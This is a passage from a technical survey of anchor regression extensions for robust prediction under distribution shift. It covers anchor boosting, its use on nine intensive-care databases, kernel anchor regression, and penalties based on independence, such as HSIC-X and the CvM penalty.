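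He proposes three stopping rules. The simplest is to use the iteration with the smallest training objective. A looser rule, which he used for his main results, is to use the iteration with the largest objective among those at most 10% above the minimum. The most general rule requires a separate, well-tuned model that predicts $W\mathbf{Y}$ from both the covariates and the anchors. In the population, no function of the covariates alone can achieve a smaller objective than the best such model, so boosting should stop before its training objective falls below the separate model's.

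### Simulated shifts and flat extrapolation

Bühlmann tested the method on 300 training observations with 10 covariates, two standard normal anchors and one hidden variable:

$$X_j = A_1 + A_2 + 2H + \varepsilon_j, \qquad Y = f(X_2, X_3) - 2A_1 + 3H + \varepsilon_Y .$$

The anchor $A_1$ acts directly on the outcome, so it is not an instrument. In one model, $f$ is a step function that drops from 2 to 0 as the covariates increase. The other model adds the linear term $X_2 + X_3$. The 2,000 test observations have either a moderate shift, with anchor means drawn around 1 with standard deviation 2, or a strong shift, with anchor means around 10. If the two anchors shift independently, their second moment under the moderate shift is at most 7 times the training value in every direction, which is the limit in the linear theorem for $\gamma = 7$. Under the strong shift, it reaches about 200 times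 the training value.

The table shows how much anchor boosting with $\gamma = 7$ reduced absolute test error, relative to the same base learner without the anchor penalty. Bühlmann averaged over 100 runs and did not tune $\gamma$.

| Function, shift | Base learner | Median error | 80% quantile | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps, moderate | Forest | 23.2% | 22.3% | 16.7% |
| Steps, moderate | Linear + forest | 23.5% | 22.7% | 18.3% |
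| Steps, strong | Forest | 28.6% | 25.0% | 18.0% |
| Steps, strong | Linear + forest | 65.6% | 57.1% | 39.5% |
| Steps + linear, moderate | Forest | 12.5% | 11.1% | −3.7% |
| Steps + linear, moderate | Linear + forest | 19.5% | 18.9% | 12.6% |
| Steps + linear, strong | Forest | −100.8% | −73.9% | −30.1% |
| Steps + linear, strong | Linear + forest | 83.3% | 73.4% | 47.6% |

In the model with a linear term and under the strong shift, the anchor penalty doubles the forest's median error but removes most of the combined learner's error. Bühlmann attributes this to the forest being unable to follow a linear function under a strong shift.

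A rough calculation shows how this produces a reversal. The ten covariates are nearly equal, so we can treat them all as $S = A_1 + A_2 + 2H$. In training $S$ rarely exceeds 7, but under the strong shift it is around 20, and the average outcome is then $2 \cdot 20 - 2 \cdot 10 = 20$. To the right of the steps, the function that minimises ordinary squared error is about $2.67S$, and the one that minimises the anchor loss is about $1.56S$. A forest cannot extrapolate either line beyond the training data, because its predictions are averages of training outcomes. If its predictions level off where $S$ is about 5, they stop at 13 with squared error and at 8 with the anchor loss, which is 7 and 12 below the average outcome. The ordinary forest does better only because its slope is too steep, which partly offsets the flat extrapolation.

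The linear part of the combined learner does extrapolate to $S = 20$. It predicts about 48 without the penalty and 26 with it, so the error falls from 28 to 6. In the model without the linear term, the penalty moves the forest's predictions from about 3 to $-2$, closer to the average outcome of $-20$ under the strong shift.

The 83.3% is also due in large part to a weak baseline, since a linear model with the wrong slope is very inaccurate that far out. Compared with an ordinary forest, anchor boosting with the combined learner improves the three error measures by 15.2%, 19.2% and 23.6%.

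In a third model, each covariate responds to the anchors with its own random coefficients, which makes the covariates less alike. Under a strong shift, the median error falls by 9.6% with the forest and by 28.5% with the combined learner. Bühlmann used this model to rank covariates by how much the error rises when their values are shuffled. Anchor boosting with the combined learner ranked the two covariates that enter $f$ much higher than the standard random forest importance measure did.

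### Leaf values that minimise the anchor loss

Londschien, Burger, Rätsch and Bühlmann rebuilt the method in 2025 for large data sets, in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*. Their version uses LightGBM, a fast library for boosted trees. For half the anchor loss, the gradient and the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) with respect to the predictions are

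$$g = -(y - f) - (\gamma - 1)P_A(y - f), \qquad H = \mathrm{Id} + (\gamma - 1)P_A .$$

The algorithm starts from the mean outcome and fits a tree to $-g$, as Bühlmann's does. It then keeps the tree's splits but replaces the values in its leaves, the final groups of observations. If $M$ is the matrix of 0/1 indicators for the leaves, the new values are

$$\hat\beta = -(M^\top H M)^{-1} M^\top g .$$

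The loss is quadratic, so these values minimise it exactly for the given splits. Substituting $H = W^2$ and $g = -W^2(y - f)$ shows that $\hat\beta$ is the vector of least squares coefficients from regressing $W(y - f)$ on $WM$, so each boosting step is a linear anchor regression of the current residuals on the leaf indicators. The theorem for linear anchor regression does not apply here, because a shift in the covariates moves patients between leaves instead of adding a term to the indicators.

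The new leaf values matter most when $\gamma$ is large. Suppose a leaf contains exactly the patients of one hospital, each with residual 1. At $\gamma = 50$ their pseudo-response is 50, so an ordinary leaf value would be 50. The exact update divides this by the curvature per patient, which is also 50, and gives the best value, 1. A leaf with one in twenty of each hospital's patients has a curvature of only $1 + 49/20 = 3.45$ per patient, so no single step size suits both leaves.

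Londschien and colleagues first tried the algorithm with ordinary leaf values. The best learning rate depended strongly on $\gamma$, and for $\gamma \geq 50$ the algorithm diverged even at rates of 0.001 or less. For squared error, any rate below $2/\gamma$ guarantees that the loss does not increase, so the divergence probably came from the loss for binary outcomes, whose curvature varies with the prediction. With the exact update, they use the standard rate of 0.1 without tuning. Training 1,000 trees on a million observations with 100 covariates and 6 environments takes 30 to 60 seconds on 32 processor cores. In *Anchor Boosting*, the documentation for the anchorboosting software, they advise keeping the trees small, for example at most three levels deep.

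The anchor boosting paper states that the method has no guarantee for finite $\gamma$. The one theoretical result it cites is Bühlmann's for infinite $\gamma$, which it calls "very preliminary" and describes as a result about constant risk, but Bühlmann's result covers only invariance of the residual mean. According to the paper, $\gamma$ should still measure the relative size of the shift, but this is unproven. The paper also counts flat extrapolation as a safeguard, but flat extrapolation is why the penalty doubled the forest's error in Bühlmann's simulation.

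### Choosing splits by the anchor loss

The exact update corrects the leaf values but not the splits, which still come from an ordinary fit to the pseudo-response. Suppose two equally large hospitals have mean residuals $\mu$ and $-\mu$. One candidate split separates the hospitals. Another cuts across both and separates patients with an average residual of $\delta$ from patients with an average of $-\delta$. Per patient, separating the hospitals lowers the squared error of the pseudo-response by $\gamma^2\mu^2$ but the anchor loss by only $\gamma\mu^2$. The split across hospitals lowers both by $\delta^2$. At $\gamma = 9$, the tree separates the hospitals whenever $\mu$ exceeds $\delta/9$, but this lowers the anchor loss more than the other split only when $\mu$ exceeds $\delta/3$.

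Markus Ulmer and Cyrill Scheidegger proposed in 2025 to choose the splits using the anchor loss itself. Their proposal builds on the tree algorithm in *Spectrally Deconfounded Random Forests* (Ulmer, Scheidegger and Bühlmann, 2025), which addresses a different problem, hidden causes that affect many covariates at once. That algorithm minimises $\|Q(\mathbf{Y} - f(\mathbf{X}))\|^2$, where the matrix $Q$ shrinks the directions in which the covariates vary most. Replacing $Q$ by $T_\gamma$ gives the anchor loss.

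The tree grows one split at a time. Let $e$ be the 0/1 vector that marks the observations a candidate split would move into a new leaf. The algorithm takes $Qe$, removes the part explained by the transformed indicators of the existing leaves, and scales the remainder to length one to get $u(e)$. The split lowers the loss by exactly $(u(e)^\top Q\mathbf{Y})^2$, and the algorithm picks the candidate with the largest reduction. After each split, it recomputes all leaf values jointly by least squares. A forest averages many such trees, each grown on a random sample of the observations with a random subset of covariates available at each split.

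In an ordinary tree, splitting one leaf does not affect the others. With the anchor loss, $Q$ couples all observations, so each split changes the value of candidate splits in every leaf. Ulmer and colleagues reuse the old values for leaves that have not changed and argue that the error is small. The running time still grows clearly faster than linearly with the sample size, which Londschien and colleagues considered too slow for their data.

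The R package SDModels implements the idea and includes a function that estimates the anchor transformation (RDocumentation, 2025). A test file in the package, *tests/testthat/test-anchor.R* (2025), checks that a tree with $\gamma = 1$ makes the same predictions as an ordinary tree. This checks the implementation in the trivial case but doesn't measure performance under a shift.

### Binary outcomes

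Many medical predictions concern events, such as whether a patient's kidneys will fail. Londschien and colleagues code the outcome as $y = 1$ or $y = -1$ and model the probability of an event as $\Phi(f)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and $f$ the model's score. An ordinary residual makes little sense on this scale, so they use score residuals, which come from *Distributional Anchor Regression*:

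$$r = \frac{y\,\varphi(f)}{\Phi(yf)}, \qquad \ell(f, y) = -\sum_i \log \Phi(y_i f_i) + \tfrac12(\gamma - 1)\,\|P_A r\|^2 ,$$

with $\varphi$ the normal density. For a patient who has the event, the score residual is 0.06 at $f = 2$, 0.80 at $f = 0$ and 2.37 at $f = -2$, so confident mistakes count most. The penalty again pushes the average residual in each hospital towards zero.

The boosted version uses the normal distribution function instead of the more common logistic one because the second-order update needs a convex loss. A logistic residual never exceeds 1, so its square flattens out for very wrong predictions, which makes the penalty concave there. For a single observation, the logistic anchor loss stops being convex once $\gamma$ exceeds 2.

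They describe the loss for the normal version as convex. This holds for a single observation, the case they plot, but it can fail when patients share a hospital. If a hospital has 100 patients, all with score 0, and 19 of them have the event, then at $\gamma = 10$ the second derivative of the loss with respect to the score of one of these 19 is about $-0.3$. An update for a leaf with very few patients could therefore go in the wrong direction when $\gamma$ is large.

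### The intensive-care study

Londschien and colleagues tested linear anchor regression and anchor boosting on about 400,000 patients and 10 million observations from nine intensive-care databases on three continents.

| Database | Country | Patients | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU (207 hospitals) | USA | 188,257 | Core |
| MIMIC-IV | USA | 65,204 | Core |
| HiRID | Switzerland | 33,586 | Core |
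| MIMIC-III (2001–2008) | USA | 27,337 | Core |
| SICdb | Austria | 21,403 | Core |
| AUMCdb | Netherlands | 19,993 | Core |
| NWICU (fewer measurements) | USA | 22,969 | Evaluation only |
| PICdb (children) | China | 12,565 | Evaluation only |
| Zigong (suspected infections) | China | 2,583 | Evaluation only |

When the target is a core database, the models train on the other five core databases. For the three evaluation databases, which the study calls "truly out-of-distribution", they train on all six. The anchor is the database label.

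The four prediction tasks cover the kidneys and circulation. The kidney tasks are to predict the logarithm of creatinine 24 hours ahead and severe acute kidney injury within 48 hours. Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys filter from the blood. The circulation tasks are to predict the logarithm of lactate 4 hours ahead and circulatory failure within 8 hours. Lactate rises when tissue lacks oxygen. Each task uses 100 to 200 covariates that summarise a patient's recent history. The main baseline is the same model with $\gamma = 1$, and a second comparison uses models trained only on patients from the target database.

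For creatinine, anchor boosting reduced the mean squared error by around 1% on eICU, HiRID, MIMIC-III and NWICU and by around 3% on PICdb. Linear anchor regression improved it by 1% to 3% on SICdb, Zigong and PICdb and by less on eICU and MIMIC-III. For kidney injury, the area under the precision-recall curve, a common measure for rare events, improved by about 1% on some databases and by around 4% on PICdb. For lactate and circulatory failure, results improved on only some target databases, often those reserved for evaluation.

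These percentages are the gains at favourable values of $\gamma$, which are hard to find in advance. The natural method is to leave out one training database at a time and choose the $\gamma$ with the best average performance on the databases left out. This usually selected a value between 1 and 4, which the authors consider reasonable for the core databases but too small for the evaluation ones. Choosing $\gamma$ by the worst database instead does not work well, because some databases are harder to predict. For example, circulatory failure follows 17.8% of the observations in eICU but only 1.2% in PICdb. Differences in error between databases were much larger than the gains from the penalty, whereas under the linear theory the largest errors would occur where the shift is largest.

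In the linear models, the best $\gamma$ also depended on the elastic-net penalty, which shrinks the coefficients. Multiplying that penalty's weight by 10 lowered the best $\gamma$ by a factor of about 10. The authors know of no explanation. Boosting showed no such clear pattern, and increasing the number of trees from 500 to 2,000 barely changed how performance depended on $\gamma$. The authors infer that the anchor penalty acts mainly in the early boosting steps.

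To judge whether a gain of 1% matters, the paper counts how many target patients a model trained only on the target database would need to match the anchor model's error. By this measure, the best gains came from boosting on MIMIC-III and from linear anchor regression on eICU, SICdb and Zigong, and were equivalent to about doubling the number of target patients. The gain on PICdb was the largest in percentage terms but small by this measure, because fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match the anchor models there. The paper concludes that the penalty helps most on the databases least like the training data. The percentage errors support this more clearly than the patient counts do, since eICU and MIMIC-III are not among the most unusual databases.

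The lactate experiments also tested other anchors. Some added admission type, insurance, ward and year to the database label, and others used diagnosis codes or individual patient identifiers alone. With each of these anchors, linear anchor regression at some $\gamma > 1$ improved predictions on SICdb, NWICU and PICdb, and boosting gave similar but noisier results. Diagnosis codes are not valid anchors, because doctors usually assign them at the end of a stay, so the patient's course influences them. They still helped, which is encouraging for users without a clean anchor, but no theorem explains why.

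### A few patients from the new hospital

A hospital that adopts a model often has some data of its own, which can be used to update the model. For boosted trees, Londschien and colleagues keep the splits learned on the external data and update only the leaf values. They send the hospital's patients through each tree in turn, compute the best leaf values for them without any anchor penalty, and take a weighted average of the old and new values. A leaf that none of these patients reach keeps its old value. They choose both the weight and the $\gamma$ of the original model by cross-validation on the hospital's patients. For linear models, they shrink the new coefficients towards those of the anchor model.

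They repeated this for increasingly large random samples of target patients, starting at 25, with 20 draws at each size. With very few target patients, using the external model unchanged works best. With more, updating it works best, and with enough, a model trained only on target patients works best. For the core databases other than SICdb, the external data were as useful as roughly 1,500 to 15,000 target patients, and they stopped helping once about 10,000 to 50,000 target patients were available. For creatinine and lactate on PICdb, they were only as useful as about 100 target patients. Some of the upper thresholds exceed the number of patients in the database, so they rest on extrapolated performance curves.

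## Kernel anchor regression and penalties on nonlinear dependence

Anchor boosting changes the predictor but keeps the linear penalty, which can miss a curved dependence of the average residual on a continuous anchor, such as the date. Several methods use a stricter penalty. They differ in how much of the dependence between the anchor and the residual $r = Y - g(X)$ they remove:

| The penalty is zero when | What can still change with the anchor |
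|---|---|
| $r$ is uncorrelated with $A$ | The mean of $r$ (along a curve), its spread and its shape |
| $\mathbb{E}[r \mid A] = 0$ | The spread and shape of $r$ |
| $r$ is independent of $A$ | Nothing |

### Kernels and feature maps

A kernel method fits a linear model to nonlinear functions of the data. A feature map $\psi$ turns a covariate value $x$ into a longer vector, for instance $\psi(x) = (x, x^2)$, so a linear function of $\psi(x)$ can be a parabola in $x$. The kernel is the inner product of two feature vectors, $k(x, x') = \langle \psi(x), \psi(x') \rangle$. Many algorithms use the features only in such inner products, so they can work with infinitely long feature vectors as long as the kernel is easy to compute. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\|x - x'\|^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, whose linear models can approximate practically any function. Kernel ridge regression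 minimises the squared error plus $\alpha$ times the squared length of the coefficient vector. With $n$ observations and their $n \times n$ kernel matrix $K$, its prediction at $x$ is $\mathbf{Y}^\top (K + n\alpha\,\mathrm{Id})^{-1} k(x)$, where $k(x)$ lists the kernel values between $x$ and the training points.

### Kernel anchor regression

Shi and Xu (2022), in *Nonlinear Causal Discovery via Kernel Anchor Regression*, use a feature map $\psi$ for the covariates and another, $\phi$, for the anchor. The predictor is $g(x) = \langle w, \psi(x) \rangle$, and the loss keeps its form:

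$$L_\gamma(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[((\mathrm{Id} - P_\phi)\, r)^2\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[(P_\phi\, r)^2\big], \qquad r = Y - \langle w, \psi(X) \rangle .$$

$P_\phi$ is the best prediction that is linear in $\phi(A)$. With a Gaussian kernel for the anchor, such predictions can approximate any function of $A$ arbitrarily closely, so $P_\phi$ is effectively the conditional mean given the anchor. The loss then penalises any dependence of the mean residual on the anchor.

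Because $g$ is linear in the features, the data transformation from the linear case works here too. Let

$$\psi_\gamma = \psi(X) + (\sqrt\gamma - 1)\, P_\phi \psi(X), \qquad Y_\gamma = Y + (\sqrt\gamma - 1)\, P_\phi Y .$$

Least squares of $Y_\gamma$ on $\psi_\gamma$ then minimises the loss, for the same reason as in the linear model.

The two-stage estimator splits the data into $n$ observations for estimating the projection and $m$ for the regression.

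1. Predict the features and the outcome from the anchor by kernel ridge regression on the first $n$ observations. At the anchor value $a$ the predictions are $\sum_i c_i(a)\psi(x_i)$ and $\sum_i c_i(a) y_i$, with weights $c(a) = (K_A + n\alpha\,\mathrm{Id})^{-1} k_A(a)$, where $K_A$ and $k_A(a)$ hold kernel values of the anchor.
2. For each of the other $m$ observations, compute
$$\tilde\psi_l = \psi(x_l) + (\sqrt\gamma - 1)\sum_i c_i(a_l)\,\psi(x_i), \qquad \tilde y_l = y_l + (\sqrt\gamma - 1)\sum_i c_i(a_l)\, y_i .$$
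3. Regress $\tilde y$ on $\tilde\psi$ by kernel ridge regression with penalty $\xi$. The result is
$$\hat g(x) = \tilde y^\top (G + m\xi\,\mathrm{Id})^{-1} v(x), \qquad G_{ll'} = \langle \tilde\psi_l, \tilde\psi_{l'} \rangle, \quad v_l(x) = \langle \tilde\psi_l, \psi(x) \rangle .$$

All these inner products can be computed from kernel values; for example, $v_l(x) = k(x_l, x) + (\sqrt\gamma - 1)\sum_i c_i(a_l)\,k(x_i, x)$. The new point $x$ is not transformed, so the anchor can again be missing at test time.

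Splitting the data also prevents the penalty from becoming a multiple of the squared error. Without splitting, this happens when every observation has its own anchor value and $\alpha$ is small, because the kernel regression then reproduces its training data and the estimated projection is close to the identity.

Shi and Xu also propose a three-stage version, which predicts the features and the outcome from separate samples and gives each regression its own $\alpha$. A shared $\alpha$ may not suit both, because one regression function can be smoother than the other.

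At $\gamma = 1$ the method is kernel ridge regression, and at $\gamma = 0$ it regresses a flexible function of the anchor out of the features and the outcome. As $\gamma \to \infty$, the term $\mathbb{E}[(P_\phi r)^2]$ dominates. This term is the objective of kernel instrumental-variable regression, the feature-space counterpart of two-stage least squares.

### Rates and identification

Shi and Xu prove one theorem about convergence and one about identification. The convergence theorem, for the three-stage estimator, assumes that the kernels and the outcome are bounded, and that the two projections and the minimiser of the loss are smooth enough and lie in the function spaces that the kernels define. Let $b > 1$ measure how fast the eigenvalues of the transformed features' covariance decay, and let $c$, between 1 and 2, measure the smoothness of the minimiser. If the projection samples are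 large enough, the estimator's anchor loss exceeds the minimum by an amount of order $m^{-bc/(bc+1)}$, which is the optimal rate.

The theorem requires very large projection samples. Even under the most favourable smoothness, it needs more than $m^3$ observations for predicting the features. For $b = c = 2$ it needs $m^{3.6}$, about 16 million when $m = 100$. The paper's experiments instead use samples of similar size for all stages. The theorem describes how fast the estimator approaches the minimiser of the anchor loss and does not cover errors after a shift.

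The identification theorem assumes a model that is linear in the features:

$$
\begin{aligned}
H &= B_{HA}\,\phi(A) + \varepsilon_H, \\
\psi(X) &= B_{XA}\,\phi(A) + B_{XH} H + \varepsilon_X, \\
Y &= \langle w_0, \psi(X) \rangle + B_{YA}\,\phi(A) + B_{YH} H + \varepsilon_Y .
\end{aligned}
$$

The coefficient vector $w_0$ describes the causal effect of $X$. The minimiser of the loss differs from it by

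$$w_\gamma - w_0 = \Sigma_\gamma^{-1}\,(s_\perp + \gamma\, s_\parallel),$$

where $\Sigma_\gamma$ is the second moment of the transformed features. The vector $s_\perp$ is the bias from hidden confounding that the anchor does not explain. The vector $s_\parallel$ is the bias from effects of the anchor on the outcome that bypass $X$. The theorem lists four cases in which $w_\gamma = w_0$:

- There is no hidden confounding and $\gamma = 0$.
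- The anchor's effects that bypass $X$ add up to zero, as for an instrument, and $\gamma = \infty$.
- Both of these conditions on the model hold, and $\gamma$ is arbitrary.
- The two biases point in opposite directions, $s_\parallel = -a\, s_\perp$ with $a > 0$, and $\gamma = 1/a$.

For a linear example of the last case, let $X = A + H$ and $Y = X + H - A/2$, with $A$ and $H$ independent and of variance 1. Then $s_\perp = 1$ and $s_\parallel = -1/2$, and $\gamma = 2$ gives exactly the causal coefficient 1. We cannot determine this value of $\gamma$ from the data, because $H$ is unobserved.

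The case $\gamma = \infty$ also needs a condition that the theorem does not list. The anchor must move the features in every direction in which the bias $s_\perp$ has a component, because the bias disappears only if $\Sigma_\gamma$ grows in all these directions. A binary anchor moves the features in at most two directions.

### Experiments with kernel anchor regression

The "causal discovery" in the paper's title means estimating the average outcome when someone sets $X$ to a given value. The method does not learn which variable causes which, and Shi and Xu used a separate algorithm to check the direction in their real data.

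In the main simulation, a hidden variable affects both covariate and outcome, the anchor also acts directly on the outcome, and the true effect is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. With 700 observations, $\gamma = 2$ and 50 repetitions, both versions of kernel anchor regression came closer to the true effect than kernel instrumental-variable regression, kernel ridge regression, kernel regression with the anchor regressed out, and four linear methods. The three-stage version was slightly better than the two-stage one. Because both biases point the same way, none of the four identification cases applies to this design, so the identification theorem does not explain the result.

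A second simulation uses a valid instrument, for which the recommended choice in theory is $\gamma = \infty$. Kernel instrumental-variable regression did better than most of the seven finite values of $\gamma$ that Shi and Xu tried, but worse than $\gamma = 2$. For each method they chose the first-stage penalty that gave the smallest error against the known true effect, which is impossible with real data.

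To test the methods under shifts, they trained on observations with a negative anchor and tested on the rest, then swapped the two halves. Kernel anchor regression had the lowest prediction error and changed least between the two directions. Ordinary kernel ridge regression also had fairly low error in both.

The real-data example relates smoking to medical spending for 1,000 people from a US survey, with the last age at which a person smoked as the anchor. After training on men, kernel anchor regression predicted women's spending better than the other kernel methods and linear anchor regression. The anchor is questionable because illness can make people quit smoking and also raises their spending. Moving from men to women is also not a shift in the anchor.

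### Why the linear theorem does not hold in feature space

Shi and Xu do not prove a guarantee on worst-case risk, but the algebra of the linear proof also works for kernels. Suppose a shift adds a vector $v$ to the feature equation, where $v$ is independent of the noise and has second moment at most $\gamma$ times that of the anchor's effect in training. Then the worst-case risk over such shifts equals the kernel anchor loss.

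However, a real shift in the covariates does not produce such a vector. With $\psi(x) = (x, x^2)$, moving $x$ to $x + \delta$ changes the features by

$$\psi(x + \delta) - \psi(x) = (\delta,\; 2x\delta + \delta^2).$$

The second entry depends on $x$, and therefore on the noise in $x$. This is the same mixing of shift and noise that made the theorem fail in the quadratic example. Conversely, adding the same nonzero $v$ to everyone's features cannot correspond to any change in the covariates, because the second feature must remain the square of the first, and for a given $v$ this is possible for at most one value of $x$.

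The same holds for the Gaussian kernel. Since $k(x,x) = 1$, all its feature vectors have length 1, and any two of them are at most $\sqrt 2$ apart, however far the covariates move. For large $\gamma$, the set in the formal theorem contains much longer vectors. The theorem therefore covers shifts that no covariate can produce and omits those that covariates do produce.

This objection also affects the model behind the identification theorem. If the noise in the feature equation were independent of the anchor, changing the anchor would add the same vector to every unit's features. With either of these feature maps, that is possible only if the anchor has no effect on the covariates or determines them completely. The identification theorem still holds if the noise terms are merely uncorrelated with one another and with $\phi(A)$, because its proof uses only covariances. That assumption is not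 enough for the robustness theorem, which also requires the noise to keep its second moment after a shift. The robustness theorem would need a representation of the covariates on which shifts act additively.

### Penalising the conditional mean

The anchor's effect can be nonlinear without causing this problem. Székely, Sippel and colleagues (2022), in *Robust detection and attribution of climate change under interventions*, keep a linear predictor and add nonlinear functions of the anchor to the penalty. They show that this makes the residual mean-independent of the anchor, through a connection to the correlation ratio that Rényi studied in 1959, the share of a variable's variance that the best function of another variable explains. For a residual with mean zero, the penalty is

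$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[r \mid A])^2\big] = \eta^2\, \mathrm{Var}(r),$$

where $\eta^2$ is the correlation ratio. The penalty can also be written as a search over functions of the anchor. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, any function $h$ with $\mathbb{E}[h(A)^2] = 1$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[h(A)\,r] = \mathbb{E}\big[h(A)\,\mathbb{E}[r \mid A]\big] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[r \mid A])^2\big]},$$

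with equality when $h$ is proportional to $\mathbb{E}[r \mid A]$. The conditional-mean penalty is therefore the square of the maximum that Bühlmann proposed as a penalty, if $h$ ranges over all such functions.

One can use $q$ functions of the anchor, such as powers or indicators for intervals, as the anchors in the linear formula. Each function also fits some noise, so with $n$ observations the projection captures about $q/n$ of the ordinary residual variance. This makes $\gamma$ act like a smaller value, as small hospitals do. With 1,000 observations and 50 functions, $\gamma = 100$ acts like about 17.

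For a linear predictor, the theorem still holds exactly if the equations for $X$, $Y$ and $H$ are linear and the anchor enters them through $M h(A)$, because $h(A)$ can replace $A$ in the proof. For a nonlinear predictor, the residual has the same mean at every anchor value in the training data when the penalty term is zero. This does not require Bühlmann's assumption that the mean residual is linear in the anchor. No theorem for nonlinear predictors links a finite $\gamma$ to a set of shifts.

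### Penalising all dependence

An anchor can affect the spread of a covariate without affecting its mean, and then no penalty on the mean residual has any effect. Saengkyongam, Henckel and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Independent Instruments*, simulate such a case:

$$X = A\,\varepsilon_X + H, \qquad Y = -2X - 4H + \varepsilon_Y,$$

with all variables on the right standard normal and independent. For the predictor $bX$, let $d = -2 - b$. Given $A = a$, the residual has mean zero for every $b$, and its variance is

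$$d^2 a^2 + (d - 4)^2 + 1 .$$

Anchor regression therefore returns the least squares coefficient, $b = -4$, at every $\gamma$. The variance is the same at every anchor value only when $d = 0$, which gives the causal coefficient $-2$. If the second moment of $A$ rises from 1 to 9, the risk of least squares rises from 9 to 41, while the risk of the causal coefficient stays at 17.

The paper's general model is $X = q(A, H, \varepsilon_X)$ and $Y = f(X) + u(H, \varepsilon_Y)$, where the anchor $A$ is an instrument. Bühlmann showed that an invariant predictor exists in this class. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that if conditions on the mean residual identify $f$, then so does requiring the residual to be independent of the anchor, and that the converse is false. An anchor with $m$ values gives at most $m$ conditions on the mean, but with independence even a binary anchor can identify a nonlinear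 function with more than two parameters. Whether independence identifies $f$ in a given problem depends on the distribution of the hidden term $u(H, \varepsilon_Y)$, so one cannot check it directly from data.

Their method, HSIC-X, minimises the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a kernel measure of dependence. Let $K$ hold the kernel values between residuals, $L$ those between anchor values, and let $J = \mathrm{Id} - \frac1n \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ centre them. The criterion is, up to scale,

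$$\mathrm{tr}(K J L J).$$

The dependence measure is large when pairs of observations with similar anchors tend to have similar residuals. With suitable kernels, including the Gaussian, its population value is zero exactly when the residual and anchor are independent.

The algorithm adjusts any parametric predictor by gradient descent, starting from least squares. The problem is not convex, so the algorithm afterwards tests whether the residual and anchor are independent, and restarts from a random point if the test rejects. Adding a constant to the predictor does not affect independence, so the algorithm sets the intercept to make the mean residual zero. A variant, HSIC-X-pen, adds $\lambda$ times the prediction loss to the objective and uses the largest $\lambda$ at which the test does not reject independence.

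Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that HSIC-X converges to $f$ if $f$ is a linear combination of known bounded functions, the independence condition identifies $f$, and the kernels are fixed in advance. In practice the algorithm adapts the kernel width during training, which the proof does not cover.

Their robustness result does not require identification. If the residual is independent of the anchor, its expected loss is the same under any new anchor distribution whose support lies within the training support. Nothing in the system influences the anchor, so changing the anchor's distribution leaves the distribution of the residual at each anchor value unchanged. Independence makes that distribution the same at every anchor value, so the overall distribution of the residual doesn't change either.

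A second theorem shows when the best such predictor also has the smallest worst-case risk among all predictors. It requires the set of shifts to include one that removes the confounding between $H$ and the covariates that the anchor affects, given the other covariates, while keeping the full range of $X$. This minimax result is for strong shifts, and there is no theorem for moderate shifts, where one would choose a larger $\lambda$. The results also cover only new mixtures of anchor values already seen, so they do not apply to a new hospital, whereas the linear theorem covers shifts larger than those in training.

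Independence is also a stronger assumption about the data. If one hospital records the outcome with more noise than the others, even the true $f$ leaves residuals that depend on the hospital, and there may be no predictor with independent residuals. The linear theorem allows such differences in noise.

In simulations with 1,000 observations, HSIC-X estimated the causal function better than two-stage least squares in almost all settings. With a neural network as the predictor, it did better than DeepIV and DeepGMM, two neural instrumental-variable methods that use only the mean residual. Starting the optimisation at the true parameters made little difference, so non-convexity was not a serious problem in these tests.

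Another simulation compares HSIC-X-pen with anchor regression when the anchor shifts. The anchor has a small effect on the mean of one covariate and a large effect on its spread, which favours a method that detects changes in spread. HSIC-X-pen was much more stable than least squares and anchor regression. Under weak shifts, it also predicted better than the true causal function because it can use a hidden cause that the shifts do not affect.

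On survey data for 3,010 people, with growing up near a college as the instrument, HSIC-X estimated that a year of education raises the logarithm of wages by 0.160, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.097 to 0.208. Two-stage least squares gave 0.142, with an interval from 0.050 to 0.273. HSIC-X's narrower interval relies on the wage noise having the same distribution near colleges and far from them, given the control variables.

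### A penalty that needs no anchor

Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, remove a different kind of dependence. They assume that $Y = g_0(X) + \varepsilon$, where the noise is independent of the causal prediction $g_0(X)$. The expected squared error of $g_0$ is then the same at every level of its own prediction. Their Cramér–von Mises (CvM) penalty measures how far another predictor $g$ is from having this property:

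$$\mathcal{T}(g) = \int \Big( \mathbb{E}\big[(r^2 - \mathbb{E}[r^2])\,\mathbf{1}\{g(X) \le s\}\big] \Big)^2 \, dP_g(s),$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution of the predictions. On a sample, one sorts the observations by prediction, keeps a running total of how much their squared errors exceed the average, and takes the mean square of that total. The basic version uses no anchor, so a predictor can have zero penalty even if its residuals depend strongly on the hospital.

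The penalised loss equals a worst case at any finite strength $\lambda > 0$, for nonlinear $g$ as well:

$$\mathbb{E}[r^2] + \lambda\,\mathcal{T}(g) = \sup_h \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{Q_h}[r^2] - \frac{1}{4\lambda}\int_0^1 h'(u)^2\, du \Big\}.$$

The distribution $Q_h$ reweights the observations by a function $h$ of the rank of their prediction, and strong reweighting is penalized. The identity requires no structural model. Some weights can be negative, so for large $\lambda$ the loss is only an upper bound on the worst case over probability distributions.

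Unlike the linear theorem, this guarantee does not cover shifts in hidden causes, because reweighting by the prediction changes how often each kind of patient occurs but not the distribution of $Y$ given $X$. The reweightings also depend on $g$, so each predictor has its own set of shifts, whereas the linear theorem compares all predictors on the same set.

As $\lambda \to \infty$, the method recovers $g_0$ if no predictor with zero penalty is correlated with the noise $\varepsilon$. This condition is untestable and can fail. For example, suppose $X$ and $Y$ are jointly Gaussian and the least squares solution differs from $g_0$. The least squares residual is independent of $X$, so its penalty is zero and the method returns the least squares solution at every $\lambda$.

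Yang and colleagues also fitted a small neural network in a simulation with skewed noise, in which the covariates mix a cause of $Y$ with an effect of $Y$. The network's distance from $g_0$ fell from 0.70 without the penalty to 0.41 at $\lambda = 100$, then rose to 0.80 at $\lambda = 10{,}000$. Under the strongest shift, its mean squared error was 5.01 without the penalty and 2.30 at $\lambda = 5{,}000$, compared with about 1 for $g_0$.

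With several environments, the eCvM version computes the penalty within each environment and averages the results.

### The comparison with anchor regression

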